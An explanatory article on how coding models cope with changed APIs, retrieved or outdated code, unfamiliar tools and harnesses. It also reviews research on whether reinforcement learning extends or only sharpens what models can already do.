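The second row leaves out programs that ignored the change. The share of all programs that both used the change and ran rose from about 34% to 58%, calculated from Ashik and colleagues' counts. Asking the models to reason and then check their own work raised the share to 67%. A program can also run without an error and still produce the wrong result.

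Models had more trouble with small changes to existing functions than with completely new functions. To use a modified function, a model has to depart from a nearly identical version it already learned, which isn't the case for a new one. Documentation made two models' programs for modified functions less reliable. Among programs that used the change, the share that worked fell from 42% to 14% for CodeLlama-13B and from 78% to 70% for GPT-4o mini.

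Yet the models rarely went back to the old function outright. Given documentation and instructions to check their work, they wrote 2,970 programs, and 195 of these ignored the change. A language model classified these failures and attributed 16.4% of them, about 32 programs, to using only the old function. The instructions specifically warned against that mistake. Wrong arguments were much more common, accounting for about 208 of the 781 failures among programs that used the change but didn't run. Some of those arguments may have been correct in the older version.

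The models in that study are old or small, and newer agents can do much better. In *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, Vercel tested a coding agent on features new in version 16 of Next.js, its framework for building websites. The agent passed 53% of the tests without documentation, and all of them when it was always given a file containing a compact index of the documentation.

The same documentation didn't help by default when it was packaged as a skill, which the agent had to open itself. In 56% of cases, the agent never opened it. Explicit instructions to use the skill raised the pass rate to 79%. An agent trained on a lot of code for older versions of Next.js may be less likely to check the documentation, and so miss what changed in the new version. To prevent this, newer releases of Next.js add a notice to each project, headed "This is NOT the Next.js you know", telling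 agents to read the documentation supplied with the framework.

### When retrieval makes the code worse

Searching by similarity finds code that looks like the request, but the model may need different code. *What to Retrieve for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation?* (2025) compared several kinds of retrieved material for writing whole functions in existing projects. The surrounding context helped most, and information about how to call the project's functions also helped, but similar code sometimes lowered the scores. The paper suggests that a project often contains a close match for a few missing lines but rarely for an entire function, so a retrieved function tends to do something slightly different from what the task requires.

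In *MRCoder* (2026), the quality of the generated programs improved at first as the list of retrieved results grew, then declined. Longer lists included more of the relevant code but also more irrelevant code.

Cheng and Mastropaolo measured the effect of similar code from outside the project. Each of their 230 Java tasks asked for one function. The prompts included either no examples, the same three general examples every time, or the three closest matches from a collection of 100,000 Java functions with descriptions. The table shows pass@1 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b when it always generated the most probable token.

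| System prompt | No examples | Fixed examples | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 39.6% | 14.3% | 26.1% |
| With a rule to keep to the given signature | 42.2% | 20.4% | 37.0% |
| Most detailed | 40.0% | 29.6% | 39.6% |

With the shortest system prompt, retrieved examples hurt the model's performance, though less than fixed examples did. Adding a rule to follow the function signature in the task recovered most of the loss from retrieved examples, perhaps because they had led the model to copy their form when the task required a different one. When Cheng and Mastropaolo let the model choose tokens more randomly, retrieved examples with the most detailed prompt did slightly better than no examples, at 44.8% against 42.6%. In Python, the examples made little difference under any of these prompts.

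Examples from other projects therefore helped Codex but hurt gpt-oss-20b. Both the scoring and the models differed. Codex needed examples of the kind of answer to give, whereas developers have since trained models to follow instructions directly. When a model can already identify the task from the instructions, a loosely related example adds little and may distract it.

Retrieved code can also be relevant but out of date if a project changes and nobody updates the search index. In *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 17 functions whose arguments had changed, from five Python projects. They asked two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and GPT-4.1-mini, to write code that called each function, and didn't tell the models whether the retrieved definition was current.

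With the outdated definition, Qwen wrote the old form of the call in 15 of the 17 cases and GPT-4.1-mini did so in 13. Neither model wrote the old form with the current definition or with no definition, but with no definition they got only one of the 17 calls right. So the models depended almost entirely on the retrieved text, the reverse of what happened with ndonnx. These internal functions seem to have been unfamiliar to the models, which therefore had few learned patterns that conflicted with the retrieved text.

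It was reasonable for the models to follow the outdated definition, because the prompt told them to rely on the retrieved code and nothing in it indicated that the code was outdated. When Weng and colleagues supplied both the old and new definitions, the models used the old form much less often, and the order of the definitions made no overall difference. Neither definition was labeled as current, so the models may have judged from the surrounding code, where the available variables would often fit the new arguments better.

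## Whether reinforcement learning weakens the pull of familiar answers

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text that people wrote, so common code influences it more than rare code. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks rewards code that works, even if it is unusual. Enough of this training might therefore make the model's accuracy depend less on how familiar the code is.

### How the training works

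A round of reinforcement learning on code goes roughly like this:

1. The model writes several programs for the same task, often 8 or 16.
2. A computer runs tests on each program and assigns a reward. In the simplest version, a program earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.
3. The training software compares each reward with the group's average.
4. It adjusts the network's weights so that programs with above-average rewards become more probable and the others less probable.

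Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained a large open-weight model, Kimi K2.7 Code, in this way. They use a common formula for the third step, where $R_i$ is the reward of program $i$:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

If two of eight programs pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing program gets a score of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

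Under this reward, `return b + a` earns exactly as much as `return a + b`. The developers also choose the tasks, so they could set thousands in Gleam if they wanted to. But the model's existing habits still matter, because the model writes the programs that the tests judge. With a pass/fail reward, the average update for a task $x$ points in the direction

$$\sum_y q(y \mid x)\, R(y)\, \nabla \ln q(y \mid x)$$

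Here $q(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes program $y$, and $\nabla \ln q(y \mid x)$ is the change in the weights that would make $y$ more probable. Even an excellent program adds almost nothing to the sum if its probability is near zero. If a task has two correct solutions, and the model writes one 10% of the time and the other 0.1%, training reinforces the first a hundred times as often. Reinforcement learning therefore directly discourages wrong answers that the model writes often, but it does little to make rare correct answers more common.

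### The chance of finding a rare solution

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$.

| Success rate per attempt | 8 attempts | 128 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 8% | 72% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 12% | 64% |
| One in a million | 0.0008% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

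Success rates as low as those in the last row can easily occur. If a program in an unfamiliar language takes 20 decisions, and the model gets each one right half the time, it will write a correct program about once in a million attempts.

Developers can help a model start improving sooner by giving partial credit. In the training by Mehta and colleagues, a program that met 3 of 12 new requirements earned 0.25, while one that met all 12 but broke something that had worked before earned nothing. Even when all eight attempts fail, some usually score higher than others, and the model can learn from the difference.

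### o1 on common and rare tasks

OpenAI's o1 was an early test of whether this kind of training removes the effects in *Embers of Autoregression*. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave o1-preview some of the same tasks. Its accuracy at decoding shift ciphers still depended on how probable the message was, rising from 47% for the least probable text to 92% for the most probable. It was also less accurate when the answer was improbable on the three other tasks that tested this, including reversing a list of words.

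o1 had much less trouble with rare tasks than with rare answers. When forming acronyms from the second letters of words, GPT-4 was correct only 3% of the time, while o1 was correct 99.9% of the time, close to its 100% with first letters. o1 also scored about the same on the common and rare versions of the four other tasks.

Scores so close to 100% might hide a difference in difficulty, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the words much more accurately in alphabetical order than in reverse. When the hidden message was improbable text, it decoded the common 13-place cipher more accurately than a 12-place one.

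The length of o1's reasoning was another sign of difficulty, since a reasoning model can match its accuracy on an easier task by working longer. o1 used far more tokens on second-letter acronyms than on first-letter ones, and far more on the rare cipher than on the common one. On the other three pairs of tasks, it used about the same number for both versions.

The improvement over GPT-4 may not come from reinforcement learning alone. GPT-4 answered plain prompts, whereas o1 always reasons before it answers. OpenAI also disclosed little about other differences between the models.

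No one appears to have published a direct repeat of these tests on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence comes from the planning tasks with random names, where familiarity mostly affected how much Gemini 3.1 Pro had to reason, as it did for o1 on acronyms.

### Whether training adds abilities or sharpens old ones

If reinforcement learning can only reinforce solutions that a model already writes occasionally, it may make the model more reliable without extending what it can do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before and after training on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of $k$ attempts.

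An invented example with two problems shows why they used many attempts.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model looks eight times better on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve problem B. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images, where the trained models did better with one attempt but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem.

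The code experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 12,000 programming-contest problems and a 14-billion-parameter model called DeepCoder. The tests included 279 LiveCodeBench problems. Code suits this method because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, whereas a model can guess the numerical answer to a mathematics problem. The original model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

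This is good evidence that the training narrowed what those models could do, but the code results are weaker evidence about pretraining, because both starting models had already had further training. DeepCoder's had learned to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which had been trained with reinforcement learning. If that earlier training had created new abilities, the starting model would already have had them.

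Yue and colleagues also argue that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the original models, because those models assigned it low perplexity. This analysis used only two mathematics problems. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training, or training in which a model acts and receives the results over many turns, might do more than the methods they tested.

Outside programming, studies have found wider gains. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to half-trained models and raised their mathematics scores with both one attempt and 32. In *KARL* (2026), an agent trained to search for information did better with the best of two attempts than the original model did with the best of 16. These are still small numbers of attempts, and the original models in the experiments by Yue and colleagues often needed more to catch up.

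### Learning an invented language

The strongest reply on code comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They turned Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots by their coloured tape, into a small programming language. One kind of instruction removes the colour at the front of the tape and uses it to choose the next step, and the other adds a colour at the end. The researchers invented both the language and the puzzles, so no model could have trained on solutions, and they explained the rules in the prompt.

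The researchers used puzzles in which a program must accept only tapes containing a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model failed all 100 test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. They then trained it on 742 similar puzzles in three ways.

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | No progress |
| Share of tests passed | Early progress, but under 0.01% of programs fully correct |
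| Share of tests passed, then pass or fail | All test puzzles solved |

In the third case, the share of correct programs stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps after the switch to pass/fail scoring, then rose suddenly. Earlier training with partial credit had apparently brought the model close enough to find some complete solutions.

The model might have been able to solve the puzzles before training, but very rarely. A success rate of one in 100,000 would probably go unnoticed in 12,800 failed attempts, whereas 450 training steps with Sun and colleagues' usual settings produce about 350,000 attempts, enough to expect a few successes at that rate. But a language model gives nearly every program a probability above zero, so there is always some chance of success. The claim that training only sharpens old abilities is therefore interesting only if it implies a limit on what training can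 achieve, and here a model went from no observed successes to solving every puzzle.

Yue and colleagues may still be right about ordinary pass/fail training. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) supports them with experiments on three models of under 2 billion parameters. The experiments used two operations on five-digit strings, moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. Every model could do each operation almost perfectly, but none could combine them on the test problems. Qu gave some of the models worked examples of combinations, then trained all the models with a pass/fail reward. The table shows pass@1 before and after the reinforcement learning.

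| Worked examples | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| 300 | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

Gemma is the exception in the first row. Qu later found that, before reinforcement learning began, Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts at each. A few initial successes can therefore be enough, but reinforcement learning had nothing to reinforce in a model with none.

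Some other models in the study learned the addition step only from combinations. After 300 examples, they could sometimes use it in combinations, but they got it right at most 1% of the time when asked for it alone. The skill depended on the form in which they had practised it, as we would expect if models are more accurate on inputs closer to their training data.

Sun and colleagues found similar limits. Practice on other pattern-matching puzzles prepared their model for the target puzzles, but practice on equally hard puzzles about binary numbers did not. On one harder family of puzzles, the model never wrote a correct program, even when it received partial credit.

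They also trained the model to write simulations of bouncing balls, using only the easiest versions of six types of problem. It then solved 70–85% of new problems at that level, 50–75% one level up, 15–50% two levels up, and under 10% at the hardest level. It solved 60–70% of problems that combined two types it had practised separately, such as a moving box and gravity, up from nearly none. It solved almost none of the problems that needed a different approach, such as recognising that a ball's path would repeat for ever. So accuracy still fell with distance from the training problems, though the more distant problems were also harder.

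### What larger coding agents gain

Mehta and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Kimi, a much larger model, on 1,700 realistic tasks. Each task required it to change an existing project or produce something specific with command-line tools. They then tested it on other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fix or extend a project | 60.1% | 64.8% |
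| DeepSWE | Add a large feature | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Hard command-line tasks | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Longer, harder command-line tasks | 0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | Build a complete system over several hours | 5% | 25% |

The rise from zero on Terminal-Bench 4 may not reflect a new ability, because it comes from five of 66 tasks in a single run. If the original model had a 10% chance of solving each of those five, it would fail all of them in one run 59% of the time. Testing the original model with many attempts would help show whether the ability is new.

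The original model's failures suggest that it already had most of the knowledge it needed. In its typical failed attempt on DeepSWE, it passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. On one task with 20 requirements, it built nearly everything, but it defined two functions in the wrong place and so failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model put the functions where the specification required and passed all 137 tests.

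Mehta and colleagues conclude that the training taught a way of finishing work rather than knowledge of particular subjects. Their examples fit that conclusion, though they chose them from tasks that only the trained model solved. They also work for Surge AI, whose experts wrote the training tasks, so the company has an interest in a good result.

### Practice as a new training distribution

Reinforcement learning trains a model partly on its own attempts and the output of the tools it uses, some of which may have no human author. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), a model received only software projects, without problem reports or tests, and had to invent and solve its own tasks. It improved more than a model that practised on supplied problems and tests. The number of public repositories is a poor guide to how much such a model has practised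 in a language or with a tool.

A coding agent's tools belong to its harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, carries out its actions and returns the results. Developers can run reinforcement learning inside a specific harness, as Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did with three existing harnesses in *LEGO-RL*.

Practice may make one way of editing files more familiar than another. The edit tool for Anthropic's Claude replaces one piece of text with another, while OpenAI's takes a patch that marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus. *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, published by OpenAI, strongly recommends OpenAI's patch tool because the model "has been trained to excel at this diff format". It says other custom tools can work but need more tuning and experimentation. According to Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, an OpenAI employee has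 acknowledged that the company trained the Codex models for the Codex harness.

Reinforcement learning could make newer models worse at using third-party tools. Willison (2026) reports that the programmer Armin Ronacher found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes misused the edit tool in Pi, an independent harness, while older Claude models did not. Ronacher suspects that the newer models were trained with an edit tool that forgives small mistakes. If an edit with an unnecessary field still succeeded in training, it would earn the full reward, and the model would not learn to leave the field out. A stricter tool would reject that edit.

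That explanation is plausible, but it is a guess about training that Anthropic hasn't described. Researchers could test it by training two copies of a model, one with a forgiving tool and the other with a strict one, then testing both in Pi.

### Agents with renamed tools

In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of unfamiliar tools, though in a text game about household chores rather than in programming. They trained small Qwen models with one set of tools, then renamed the tools or grouped 13 of them into five. The new prompt described the changed tools, which could do the same things as before.

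Renaming alone did little harm, but grouping did a lot. A model trained to walk to a countertop by writing the first line below now had to write the second.

```
Go(receptacle="countertop 1")
ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="countertop 1")
```

One trained model wrote `GoTo("countertop 1")` instead, which was wrong under both sets of rules. In the worst case, reinforcement learning made a 7-billion-parameter model less able to follow unfamiliar instructions. It scored 2.7% with the grouped tools, compared with 13.5% for the same model without that training.

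The information a model received in training made a large difference. Kim and colleagues trained some models with one-line descriptions of the tools, and others with detailed descriptions and a list of the tools that currently worked. With the better of two training methods, the model given brief descriptions lost 47.8 percentage points when the tools changed, while the one given detailed information lost 17.3, falling from 86.9% to 69.6%. The second model still had the detailed information during the test, which may have made the new tools easier to use. It may also have learned to read descriptions instead of memorising one form of command.

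Coding agents seem to cope better with a change of harness. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents 58 series of requests, first in a very simple harness and then in others. Pass@1 showed no clear change in seven of 12 comparisons and fell in the other five. The changes ranged from zero for GPT-5.6 in one harness to a loss of 29.3 points for GLM-5.3-Flash in OpenAI's Codex. The large loss fits the idea that a model does worse with a competitor's tools, but Codex was not the only problem, because GLM-5.3-Flash broke existing features more often in every other harness too.

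*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared seven models and checked whether changing the harness altered scores more than rerunning the same test did. Some pairs of model and harness showed real differences, but no harness was consistently best. If practice with particular tools explains these differences, a model should often score best in the harness it trained in. But a harness can also suit a model because it manages long conversations well or gives clearer error messages.

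The same problem affects *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), in which researchers kept improving an agent's tools while they trained it. Removing the improved tools afterwards lowered pass@1 by up to 7.7 percentage points. This may be because the agent had come to depend on the tools, or simply because the tools were useful.

Mehta and colleagues have the best evidence that training in one harness carries over to others. Kimi was trained in a harness that offered little more than a command line, then tested in two different ones. Its score rose by 14.6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, run in Terminus 2, and by 20 points on SWE-Marathon, run in Claude Code. The SWE-Marathon gain is only four more tasks out of 20, and the earlier Terminal-Bench score came from another organisation's runs.

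Those gains show that useful habits can survive a change of tools, but the model might have gained even more in its usual harness. Researchers could measure any such loss by repeating Kim and colleagues' experiment with a leading coding agent, keeping its harness and changing only the names and format of its edit tool. They would need to count rejected edits and tokens as well as record the final score, because an agent that retries after an error message may lose time without failing the task.
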